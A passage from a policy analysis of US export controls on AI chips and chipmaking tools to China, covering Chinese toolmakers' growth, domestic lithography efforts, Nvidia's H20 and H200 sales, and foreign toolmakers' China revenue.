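Chinese companies gained most where the tools are easiest to build or the market is small. Their 35 percent share of the market for dry stripping tools is worth about $105 million a year, while their 11 percent share of the market for dry etching tools is worth about $2 billion. The leading supplier of dry stripping tools is Mattson, an American company that the Chinese investor Beijing E-Town bought in 2016, so that part of China's share came from an acquisition rather than new demand.

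Polishing tools are a better example of fabs helping a toolmaker improve. China's share of that market rose from 1.5 percent in 2022 to almost 11 percent in 2023, nearly all of it due to Hwatsing. SMIC, Hua Hong, YMTC and CXMT all use Hwatsing's machines, and the company has said this helps its research. But polishing tools are less complex than most, and of those four customers only SMIC makes advanced processors.

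These figures do not show how much Chinese fabs bought, because TechInsights does not record where each sale took place. They also combine tools for old and new chips and leave out any tools that a conglomerate builds only for its own use. A prototype that a fab is testing may bring in no revenue, so Chinese companies could be further along in lithography than their market share suggests.

### Record sales and thinner margins

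Chinese toolmakers' revenue kept growing in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins* gives these figures:

| Company | Period | Revenue | Gross margin | Change in margin from a year earlier (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naura | First nine months of 2025 | 27.1 billion yuan | 41.4% | −2.8 |
| AMEC | 2025 | 12.4 billion yuan | 39.2% | −1.9 |
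| ACM Research | 2025 | $901 million | 44.4% | −5.7 |

Naura's revenue in all of 2020 was 6.05 billion yuan. The research firm Global Net ranked Naura the world's fifth-largest toolmaker in 2025, up from eighth in 2022, according to Ma. AMEC was 13th and SMEE, the lithography company, was 20th. Global Net had to estimate some of the sales figures behind the ranking. Ma also cites brokers' forecasts of at least 46.8 billion yuan for Naura's 2025 revenue, but these look too high. To reach that figure, Naura would have needed almost 20 billion yuan in the last quarter, more than twice its average for the first three.

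Charles Shi, an analyst at Needham, attributes the falling margins to Chinese toolmakers undercutting one another for orders that used to go to foreign companies. Chinese fabs therefore get some of the benefit through lower prices, and toolmakers have less to spend on research than their sales suggest. AMEC's gross profit still rose by about 30 percent because its sales grew so much. But ACM Research, which is listed in the United States and operates mostly in Shanghai, saw its operating profit fall by more than a quarter.

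Piotech, which makes deposition tools, nearly doubled its revenue in the first nine months of 2025. But its net income fell 27 percent in the first half of the year, partly because customers were still validating its new products. Orders for new kinds of tools can therefore reduce a toolmaker's profits before raising them.

### How much of the equipment in Chinese fabs is Chinese

Chinese toolmakers have a much larger share of sales in China than worldwide, but estimates of their share in China differ. Tom's Hardware cites a DigiTimes estimate that they supplied 35 percent of the equipment in use at Chinese fabs in 2025, up from 25 percent in 2024 and above the government's target of 30 percent. TrendForce's *Three Chinese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly Enter Global Top 20* (2026) cites analysts in Nikkei who put the share at 20 to 30 percent, up from about 10 percent three years earlier.

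The estimates may differ because some count purchases in one year while others count all the tools that fabs own. The Chinese share of all tools changes slowly. If fabs had 100 tools, 25 of them Chinese, and half of their new tools were Chinese, they would have to add about 67 tools in one year to raise the Chinese share to 35 percent. Even if every new tool were Chinese, they would have to add about 15. The 35 percent figure is therefore more plausible as a share of new purchases than of all tools in use.

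Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies have about 18 percent of the domestic market for lithography tools, while CSIS puts their share at about 1 percent. Neither explains its method. The higher figure could be right if it measures the number of machines rather than their value and includes many cheap ones for packaging and older chips, since one ASML scanner costs as much as several of those.

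China's 50 percent quota for domestic equipment applies when chipmakers add capacity, according to Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025). The government has not published the rule. Infrastructure Brief reports that officials enforce it when they approve new plants, and that companies must submit tender documents showing they meet the quota. YMTC's third fab in Wuhan has already passed 50 percent, according to Tom's Hardware.

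Officials can make exceptions to the quota for Chinese tools, and they are more lenient with advanced production lines because Chinese tools for them are scarce. The quota therefore helps Chinese toolmakers most at fabs that make older chips and least at fabs that make AI processors. A fab might also meet the quota with Chinese cleaning, etching and deposition tools and still buy all its scanners from ASML. The quota applies whether or not Chinese companies can buy Nvidia's chips, so Chinese toolmakers would keep much of their new business even if the United States lifted the chip ban.

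### Chinese immersion scanners

In July 2026 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that a Chinese company had begun producing immersion DUV scanners and planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Reuters identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). Two state-owned shareholders set up Aishengna in August 2023 with registered capital of 7 billion yuan, or about $1 billion. It has taken in teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier. Huawei denies any affiliation with SiCarrier.

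Aishengna had delivered its first five lithography machines by the end of July, and fabs were validating them, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). The first customers are reportedly SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT.

ASML expects to ship 130 immersion scanners in 2026 and to increase its capacity by 30 percent in 2027, according to ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). Aishengna's planned output would be about 4 percent of ASML's in 2026 and 12 percent in 2027. But making AI chips does not require many scanners. If 25 Chinese machines were as fast and accurate as ASML's, they could print about 50,000 advanced wafers a month, most of the volume that Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to process in 2026.

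The machines need more testing and are far from matching ASML's, according to the source who spoke to Reuters. Analysts at JP Morgan said that making a few scanners does not prove the machines can run in mass production, which depends on their yield, overlay, speed and reliability over thousands of wafers. In *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026), Paul Triolo likewise stressed how hard it is to keep such a complex machine running around the clock for a year. Whether fabs could use the machines for 7 nanometer chips depends largely on the machines' overlay, and Aishengna has published nothing about it.

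Dependence on foreign parts could also limit production. ChinaTechNews reports that some critical parts come from Japan and that supplier delays have held back output in 2026. The Financial Times reported that Yuliangsheng's scanner, which SMIC and Huawei are testing, uses projection lenses from Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Aishengna has taken in Yuliangsheng's team, so it may rely on the same lenses, though none of these reports confirms this. If it does, it would struggle to make 20 scanners a year without a steady unauthorized supply of the lenses or a Chinese replacement.

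SMEE has said that more than 90 percent of the key components in its wafer-printing systems are Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). That share is a poor measure of independence, because a scanner cannot work without its lens, however many of its other parts are Chinese. SMEE's main success in chipmaking so far has been in i-line tools, which are much simpler than immersion scanners. Fabs also need special chemicals, and Chinese suppliers have less than 1 percent of the market for the photoresist that immersion scanners use, according to James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*.

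Forecasts still put large-scale production many years away. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected China to make immersion scanners on a commercial scale in the mid-2030s. Five machines in testing are not commercial-scale production, so they don't disprove this forecast, although ChinaTechNews suggests it was out of date within a month. James reports a forecast that China will complete its first viable scanner for 7 nanometer chips by 2038. The July news is a reason to expect both milestones somewhat sooner, but how much sooner depends on the fabs' test results.

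ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, does not see Chinese lithography companies as a competitive threat. In October 2026 he said their progress was not significant and they lacked motivation, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). He had reason to reassure investors, because ASML's shares had fallen 5.8 percent on the day of the July report. His view is still consistent with ASML's warning that the MATCH Act could backfire. Losing ASML's tools would give Chinese fabs a much more direct motive to adopt domestic scanners than losing Nvidia's chips does.

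### EUV prototypes

China is much further from a working EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype, partly from components of older ASML systems. The government wants it to produce working chips by 2028, according to TrendForce. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reports that Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing EUV lithography. His statement does not show how well the work is going.

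A Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, has shown a prototype EUV light source and says 90 percent of its components are Chinese. The source produces 15 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, while those in ASML's current machines produce at least 250. With the same optics and photoresist, a 15-watt source would take about 17 times as long to expose each wafer, so a fab would need many more machines to make the same number of chips. The light source is also only one part of a scanner.

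Langdao Silex expects to commercialize its source within three to five years. Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University suggested that China's announcements of EUV progress may be meant to persuade Washington that its controls are futile. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University said that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results and can use prototypes to attract funding. Ahn added that China announced a DUV machine a few years ago and that he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

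### Separating the chip ban from other causes

BIS issued the chip controls and the tool controls on the same day in October 2022, so comparing toolmakers' sales before and after that date cannot show which had more effect. However, Nvidia could still sell Chinese customers chips designed to fit the limits until April 2025, and all the gains in CSET's data came before then. Some fabs may have bought Chinese tools because they expected more Chinese orders for AI chips, but fear of losing their own suppliers was a stronger reason, since American toolmakers had already withdrawn engineers from YMTC.

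The tool controls explain more, because advanced fabs had to replace American suppliers. CSET thinks this almost certainly raised demand for Chinese tools. AMEC also seems to have chosen products with the controls in mind. According to Ma, its chairman, Yin Zhiyao, said in May 2025 that it would soon finish developing more than 20 types of thin-film tools that foreign governments restrict from export to China. It planned to have nearly 40 by 2029.

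The Chinese government began supporting toolmakers before either set of controls existed. It made chipmaking tools a priority after launching its Made in China 2025 industrial plan in 2015. It later invested in toolmakers mainly through the second phase of its national chip fund, the Big Fund. The third phase is expected to invest over $47 billion in the chip industry, with tools still a priority. Naura dates from 2001, and Hwatsing grew out of research that began at Tsinghua University in 2000. These companies could take over orders from American toolmakers partly because they had spent years developing products.

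The boom in older chips has probably also contributed a great deal to Chinese toolmakers' growth. TrendForce finds that they have steadily taken market share in cleaning, etching and deposition for mature nodes, and that SMEE has begun to displace foreign i-line lithography tools. Fabs at these nodes make chips for cars, appliances and industrial equipment, and a ban on Nvidia's accelerators does not change how many they sell. Most of these fabs can still buy American tools, so they buy Chinese ones more because of price, subsidies, government pressure and fear of future controls than because of current controls.

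AMEC may have learned some of what it knows from customers outside this chain. Fabs reportedly use its etching machines to make 5 nanometer chips, a node that SMIC has not fully reached, and TSMC has reportedly ordered such machines. TrendForce warns that American restrictions and purchasing bans at big foreign chipmakers are shrinking the market for Chinese tools. Losing access to the most advanced fabs could offset some of the experience that Chinese toolmakers gain at home.

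### What happened to Chinese companies under earlier controls

Economists have studied how Chinese companies respond to export controls, but they have not yet isolated the effect of the 2022 chip ban. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines a 2007 rule that required licenses to export certain dual-use goods to military users in China. BIS had drafted a list of 77 product categories and dropped 18 after a review, so the economists could compare companies that had imported the restricted goods with companies that had imported only the dropped ones, before and after the rule.

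Imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5 percent relative to their earlier average, and imports from all countries fell by 55.4 percent. The affected companies increased their research spending by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent. Their Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods filed 361 percent more patent applications related to those goods, while the suppliers' other applications did not increase significantly.

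BIS kept the goods with the most military value on its list, and Beijing may have been more likely to fund research on those anyway. But the increase in innovation came mainly from companies not owned by the state, which makes government direction a less likely explanation. A bigger problem for applying the result to chips is that a company can apply for a patent without having a machine that works reliably in a fab. A scanner may also be much harder for Chinese companies to replace than most of the goods on the 2007 list.

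Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, used financial data from 2012 to 2024 to compare companies on the Entity List with others as BIS added names over time. Listing reduced revenue by 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and total assets by 36 percent, but had no significant effect on solvency. The economists could not track whether listed companies moved business to new affiliates, so some of the lost revenue may have shifted there.

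Chinese toolmakers do not fit this average. BIS listed many of them in December 2024, yet every major one had record revenue in 2025. Listing made it harder for them to buy foreign parts. But unlike most listed companies, they were also gaining customers, because the United States had restricted their foreign competitors.

Studies agree less on how being put on the Entity List affects innovation. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025) studied companies on China's mainland stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022 and found that being put on the Entity List increased their research spending and patent applications. Han, Jiang and Mei found that sanctioned companies and their customers became less profitable and less innovative, while companies that supplied the sanctioned industries became more productive and did more original research.

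Differences in measurement may partly explain this. Some of the studies that Albertson and colleagues review measure research spending as a share of revenue. If a company's revenue falls by 58 percent, that share can double even though the company spends 16 percent less on research.

Controls may also have discouraged American and Chinese companies from seeking patents in each other's countries. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares technology fields that the United States restricted with fields that it did not. American patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40 percent in the restricted fields relative to the others, and Chinese companies also filed fewer patents abroad. Companies file patents where they expect to sell, so these declines suggest that they expected less business in each other's markets, but do not show that they invented less.

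The studies by Liu and colleagues and by Han and colleagues both suggest that controls help Chinese suppliers close to the restricted product. Those suppliers are toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC under a ban on foreign tools, and Huawei and Cambricon under a ban on Nvidia's chips. A chip ban affects toolmakers less directly, because their sales depend on how much SMIC expands and whose machines it buys. Selling China more Nvidia chips would therefore hold back Huawei more than Naura, at least while accelerators use so few of China's wafers.

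## Whether selling American chips keeps China dependent on them

The case for selling China AI chips while withholding tools relies partly on the premise that buyers who can import chips will stay dependent on them. Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips in 2026 and paid high prices for them, but Beijing decided how many they could import. It let in the H200 in small batches, reportedly for training models, and wanted companies to prefer Chinese chips for running them. On those terms, imports add computing power without making China much more dependent.

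### What Chinese buyers might depend on

Chinese companies can depend on Nvidia's software, on the performance of its chips, or on a continued supply of them, but people debating export controls often treat these as the same kind of dependence.

Software dependence comes from CUDA, the Nvidia platform that most AI programmers use. A company that switches to Huawei's chips has to rewrite and retest the code that controls the hardware, and its engineers have to learn new tools. It does most of this work only once. DeepSeek has published software for Huawei's Ascend chips, which makes switching easier for others. Software dependence can also continue without new sales, because a company can keep using CUDA for years on chips it already owns.

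How much Chinese companies depend on American chips for performance varies with the chip that Washington allows. On paper, Huawei's Ascend 910C does about five times as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H20, although the H20 has faster memory. The H200 does about twice as much as Huawei's newer Ascend 950. A Chinese company that trains models therefore has a much stronger reason to want an H200 than it had to want an H20.

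Supply dependence is the computing power a company would lose if deliveries stopped, and it gives the US government leverage. A company could still need Nvidia's chips without using CUDA, because Huawei cannot make enough. If a company runs everything on CUDA, it could still survive a cutoff by using the chips it has while its engineers adapt the code to run on other chips.

Threatening a cutoff also gives buyers a reason to prepare for one. In a hypothetical example, Nvidia's chips are worth $200 million a year more to a company than Huawei's, but a sudden cutoff would cost it $1 billion because it had no alternative ready. The company does better to switch to Huawei if it thinks a cutoff is more than 20 percent likely in any year. Chinese buyers had good reason to raise their estimates of that risk in 2025, when the H20 went from freely available to blocked to licensed in about four months.

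### The case for selling

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, made the software argument in July 2025, soon after news that Nvidia could sell the H20 again. He said he wanted to sell China enough that "their developers get addicted to the American technology stack" (Gordon 2025, *U.S.-China chip war*). He also called the H20 Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip. These points are in tension because a weaker chip is safer to sell but gives developers less reason to stay with Nvidia.

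Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more concerned about other countries. He did not want Huawei to build a "digital Belt and Road," a reference to China's program of building infrastructure abroad, or Chinese technology to become the standard.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that the United States is best served when the world's AI infrastructure uses American technology. He also said that America should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. Selling China older chips such as the H200 fits both principles. Huang also has a commercial interest in these sales. In 2025 he estimated that the Chinese market was worth about $50 billion a year.

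*How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (Brookings, 2025) argues that if China cannot buy American chips, it will invest more in its own, and Huawei will have a larger market and so more reason to invest. Huawei already sells large numbers of phones and other devices in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. If its AI chips became nearly as good as Nvidia's, buyers there might choose Huawei for their data centers too. The paper therefore recommends selling China highly capable chips, but not the best ones.

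ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* argues that sales to China pay for American research and keep Chinese chipmakers from growing large enough to compete abroad. It concedes that export policy cannot keep China dependent forever and aims only to slow China's progress. ITIF would ban sales to organizations that threaten national security and let other Chinese companies order any new chip 6 or 12 months after its release. That is far looser than the January 2026 rule, because even with a 12-month wait, Nvidia could have been selling China its Blackwell chips during 2026.

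Brookings and ITIF both assume that Chinese chipmakers lose a sale when China imports a chip. That is less true while Huawei has more orders than it can fill. More imports would lower Huawei's prices, and therefore the money it has for research, before they reduced its sales.

### The case against selling

Liza Tobin, who was China director on the National Security Council under Trump and Biden, told The Wire China that the H20 decision gave China a "bridge" between its short-term shortage and its long-term goal of self-reliance. On this view, Beijing will fund Huawei and SMIC whatever the United States sells. Imported chips would let Chinese companies train and run better models while they wait for domestic chips to improve, but would not make China any less independent in the end.

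H200 sales on the scale Washington reportedly allows would give China a large supply of computing power while its own chipmakers catch up. Ten Chinese companies have American approval, and each can reportedly buy 100,000 H200s. An H200 does as much arithmetic as an H100, so if all ten bought their full allowance, they would gain the equivalent of one million H100s, more than the 880,000 or so that Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's 2026 output.

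Members of Congress from both parties also objected to the H20 decision. Gordon reports that John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, warned against a precedent that rewards the government for licensing technology that improves China's AI. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said that by putting a price on security concerns, the government was signaling to China and American allies that US principles were negotiable.

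Before the October 2023 rule, Biden administration officials argued for months about where to draw the line. The Wire China reports that the Commerce Department proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800. The other three departments and the White House rejected the idea. In December 2024 Gina Raimondo, who had led the Commerce Department during these debates, called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand."

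Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticizes both those who want to ban chip sales to China and those who want to allow them for treating chips as a permanent chokepoint. It points out that developers can improve models through better algorithms and more efficient use of memory, as DeepSeek has done. If so, either policy would give the United States less control than its supporters expect. But efficient methods have not reduced demand for chips. Chinese companies tried to buy far more chips in 2026 than they could get.

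### The H20, from halt to return

The April 2025 halt on H20 sales left Nvidia with inventory it could not sell in China, and the company took a $5.5 billion charge. In July, after Huang met President Trump, Nvidia said the government had assured it of licenses. By then, the administration had agreed in trade talks with China to loosen several other controls in return for easier access to rare-earth magnets.

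Later, on August 11, Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from sales to China of the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308. Ray Wang, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told Gordon that the payment was an add-on to the trade deal and let the government raise revenue. Bessent suggested extending the arrangement to other industries.

The arrangement had little legal basis. In late August, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said the government had not published a regulation requiring the payment, according to Fortune (2025). A few of Nvidia's Chinese customers had licenses by then, but the company had sold them no H20s in the quarter that ended in July. Fortune (2025) reported that Kress thought H20 sales could reach $5 billion in the next quarter if geopolitical problems eased.

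Chinese authorities, meanwhile, were discouraging buyers. Officials warned companies against using Nvidia's chips for government-related work, and a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said the H20 was neither advanced nor safe. Regulators summoned Nvidia to ask whether the chip had security risks, after a White House official suggested that Nvidia chips could contain location tracking to combat smuggling. Nvidia replied that its chips have no "kill switches" or back doors.

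Wang predicted that this guidance would not stop companies such as Alibaba and Tencent from buying the chips, because they needed them. He was wrong about the H20. Nvidia reported record revenue of $57 billion on its November earnings call, *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). Only about $50 million of it came from the H20, and large orders never arrived, according to VectorShift's summary of the call. The H20 revenue was 1 percent of what Kress had thought possible, and a 15 percent share of it would have been $7.5 million.

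Nvidia blamed poor H20 sales in China on both geopolitics and stronger competition. The sales figures alone don't show whether the main cause was the Chinese government stopping companies that wanted the chip or those companies finding something better. The H20 was weak enough for both explanations to be plausible.

### The H200, from approval to halt

In December 2025, less than two months after meeting Chinese President Xi Jinping in South Korea, Trump approved sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. This time the government's share was 25 percent, which Trump called a tariff, according to ABC News.

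Unlike the H20 payment, the new one is an import tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, Nvidia brings them into the United States, and the government charges a 25 percent tariff before they go on to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). This avoids a legal problem, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports but allows tariffs on imports.

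American approval turned out to be easier to get than Chinese approval. By May 2026 the US government had approved about ten buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and JD.com. But each purchase also needed approval from China's National Development and Reform Commission, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, and for months few chips shipped. In mid-July the American official Jeffrey Kessler said deliveries had begun, but in very small numbers, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026).

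The Information reported that month that Chinese officials had told buyers that companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek could get permission to buy limited quantities of H200s for training. For inference, or running finished models, officials wanted them to prioritize Chinese processors. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, at most a fifth of what the US government appeared willing to license.

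ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s over the summer. Beijing wanted companies to keep most of their remaining allowance in Hong Kong, but the city lacks the electricity to run that many. At 700 watts each, 600,000 H200s would use 420 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling.

About 600,000 Nvidia chips were in storage in Hong Kong by early November, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000, and small quantities had also entered mainland China through intermediaries.

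Nvidia probably had not sold most of the chips that were in Hong Kong. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, 600,000 H200s would bring in $18 billion, but the company reported less than $3.3 billion in licensed sales to China for the two quarters through October. Tom's Hardware had reported in August that Nvidia was holding around 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers. Beijing's refusal therefore left much of the financial risk with Nvidia.

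On November 17 Kress, who was interim chief executive after Huang's brief resignation, said Nvidia itself had stopped shipping China licensed chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

Nvidia's halt in AI chip sales to China may have had American causes as well as Chinese ones, so it is poor evidence of what Chinese buyers wanted. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) links the news to increased scrutiny of Nvidia's China sales after revelations about Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese spy. The company's new chair, Harvey Jones, said national security was "making major changes in our marketplace," according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Caixin also described the new management as more cautious about China.

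### What Nvidia earned from China

China provided 21 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2022 and 13 percent in 2024, according to The Wire China. Nvidia's sales there nearly tripled over those two years, but its sales elsewhere grew faster. The table shows how little Nvidia has earned since from data center chips it needed a license to sell in China.

| Quarter ended | Licensed data center chip sales to China | Comparison |
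|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | None | $46.7 billion in total revenue |
| October 2025 | About $50 million | $57.0 billion in total revenue |
| July 2026 | Less than $890 million | $89 billion in data center revenue |
| October 2026 | $2.4 billion | $107.6 billion in data center revenue |

The July 2026 figure comes from Kress's statement, reported in ifeng's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026), that H200 sales to China were under 1 percent of data center revenue. By the next quarter the share had risen to 2.2 percent, based on the data center revenue that Nvidia reported. Nvidia's August forecast for that quarter had assumed no revenue from data center computing chips in China.

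Nvidia's growth without China weakens the claim that it needs Chinese sales to pay for research. Its revenue for the October 2026 quarter was about double that of a year earlier. Nvidia could come to need those sales if demand elsewhere fell.

Huang has told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95 percent to zero, but IDC put it at 34 percent for the first half of 2026. He probably meant only Nvidia's main data center accelerators. Graphics cards that companies also use for AI could explain much of the difference.

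Orders for a card that complies with the export rules suggest that Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500s, which are weaker than the H200. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) puts their total list price at over $35 billion.

Nvidia may never deliver most of those cards. *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia might be able to fill only 5 to 10 percent of the orders. *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order*, published later by Tom's Hardware, put the orders at $70 billion and the share Nvidia could fill at 1 percent. Orders during a shortage also tend to overstate demand, because a company that expects to receive a tenth of its order may ask for ten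 times what it needs.

### What China's reluctance shows

China's small purchases could mean that its companies no longer need Nvidia, that Beijing fears they depend on it too much, or that Beijing was holding out for a better deal. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| Observation | Companies no longer need Nvidia | Beijing fears dependence | Beijing is bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
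| Unofficial H200 prices in China | Fall toward those of Chinese chips | Stay high | Stay high |
| Beijing lifts its import limits | Companies buy few chips | Unlikely until Chinese chips can replace imports | Companies buy many chips |
| Washington offers better chips or another concession | Little changes | Beijing still limits imports | Beijing approves large imports |
| Huawei's output grows | Orders for Nvidia chips keep falling | Beijing cuts import quotas further | Quotas follow the trade talks instead |

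High prices suggest that Chinese companies still need Nvidia's chips. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were offering a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price of a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. Rising memory prices worldwide probably explain part of the increase, but buyers would not pay so much if Huawei could supply an equally good chip.

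This demand comes from performance and scarcity as much as from software. Chinese alternatives cannot yet match the H200, according to AsiaOne, and the H200 is especially useful for training when combined with Nvidia's software. DeepSeek's failure to complete a training run on Ascend chips also suggests that Chinese chips lag in training. Inference is easier to move to Chinese chips, and Chinese officials chose it as the work companies should run on them.

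Beijing allowed imports where Chinese chips were weakest and reserved the work that Huawei could do for Chinese chips. That division is the best evidence that it fears dependence. Beijing would have little reason to ration imports if it thought its companies no longer needed Nvidia, or to specify how companies could use the chips if it were only bargaining. Security fears alone explain less, because Beijing would be unlikely to let its leading AI companies train models on chips it believed contained back doors.

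Bargaining may still have played a part in Beijing's decision to turn down the H20. In August 2025 Trump said he might allow a weaker version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, which gave Beijing a reason to wait. Beijing still blocked large imports when Washington offered the much better H200, which is some evidence against this explanation, but it could have been holding out for Blackwell chips or something else. Beijing also reportedly asked for looser controls on high-bandwidth memory in the 2025 trade talks, which fits both bargaining and a wish for self-reliance.

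Offering China a large number of Blackwell chips would be a clearer test. If Beijing accepted and let companies use them for any purpose, that would suggest it had been bargaining. If it again allowed only a small number, and only for training, fear of dependence would be the better explanation. McGuire reads the House defense bill as barring Blackwell sales to China. If he is right, the bill would prevent this test for 18 months.

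If Beijing fears dependence, selling chips to China cannot make it very dependent, because China can import enough to relieve its worst shortages and send the rest of the demand to Huawei. At the assumed price of $30,000, Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales for the October quarter represents about 80,000 H200s. Together, those chips have more than a third of the computing power that Huawei produces in an average quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, so even these rationed imports added a good deal to what Chinese fabs could supply.

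## What the controls have done to foreign toolmakers' sales

The last of the four premises is that lost sales weaken foreign suppliers and leave them less money for research. Nvidia's growth since it lost most of its Chinese data center business counts against this premise, and so far the evidence from toolmakers does too. Toolmakers sold much more to China in 2024 than before the October 2022 controls, and by the time Chinese purchases leveled off, chipmakers elsewhere wanted more machines than ASML could build. Lost Chinese sales could hurt suppliers more if AI investment slumped.

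### Why sales to China rose at first

A fab that expects to lose access to a machine has a reason to buy it early. Suppose buying a scanner a year early costs a fab $5 million in interest and unused floor space, and going without one would cost it $50 million in profit. Buying early is worthwhile if the fab thinks a ban within the year is more than 10 percent likely.

Such purchases make a control look harmless at first. For example, a fab that would normally buy 10 machines a year for four years, but expects a ban after the second, might buy 20 a year for two years and then none. The toolmaker still sells 40 machines over the four years, but its sales double before they stop. If the fab had not bought early, the toolmaker would have sold only 20.

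Chinese fabs had plenty of warning before the Dutch export controls took effect. The American controls of October 2022 gave them reason to expect more, and the Netherlands agreed to its own in January 2023 but did not apply them until September. China's share of sales at ASML, the Dutch toolmaker, reached 46 percent in the third quarter of 2023, according to Caixin Global (2026).

Fear of controls was one of several causes. ASML could not fill all its Chinese orders during the chip shortage of 2021 and 2022, and it caught up when customers elsewhere postponed theirs. Circuits Assembly reported that worldwide tool sales fell 11 percent in the third quarter of 2023 as demand for chips weakened, but that China kept buying tools for older nodes. The Chinese government was also subsidizing new fabs. No published figures separate the effects of these causes.

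In October 2025, ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, dismissed concerns about stockpiling because the machines ASML had shipped were in chip factories, according to Parameter. That means customers weren't storing the machines in warehouses, but they could still have bought and installed them earlier than they otherwise would have.

The controls cost American toolmakers some sales from the start. Lam Research told investors in October 2022 that it expected to lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion of revenue in 2023. Orders from unrestricted Chinese fabs later offset much of that loss.

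### China's share of each toolmaker's revenue

The table shows China's share of sales at the five largest toolmakers, mostly from their annual reports. ASML's figures cover only new machines, while the others' also include servicing and parts. The shares include sales to foreign-owned fabs in China, such as Samsung's.

| Company | What the share measures | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
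|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Sales of new machines, year to December | 29% | 41% | 33% |
| Applied Materials | Total revenue, year to October | 27% | 37% | 30% |
| Lam Research | Total revenue, year to June | 26% | 42% | 34% |
| KLA | Total revenue, year to June | 27% | 43% | 33% |
| Tokyo Electron | Total revenue, year to March | 24% | 44% | 42% |

All five companies' shares peaked in fiscal 2024, which covers different months at each company. Tokyo Electron's fiscal 2024 began in April 2023, and ASML's ended in December 2024. Tokyo Electron's share fell least in fiscal 2025, partly because its fiscal year ended in March, earlier than most of the others'.

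Annual figures are a better guide than quarterly ones, because a few dozen scanners can move China's share of ASML's machine sales by several percentage points. That share jumped from 27 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 42 percent in the third, according to The Edge Singapore. SEMI (2025), the chip equipment industry's trade association, also recorded a notable rise in shipments to China in the third quarter.

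In October 2025 a US House committee accused five toolmakers, including ASML, of boosting China's chip industry and supporting its military through their sales. It put their combined sales to China at $38 billion in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022.

### ASML's falling share and steadier sales

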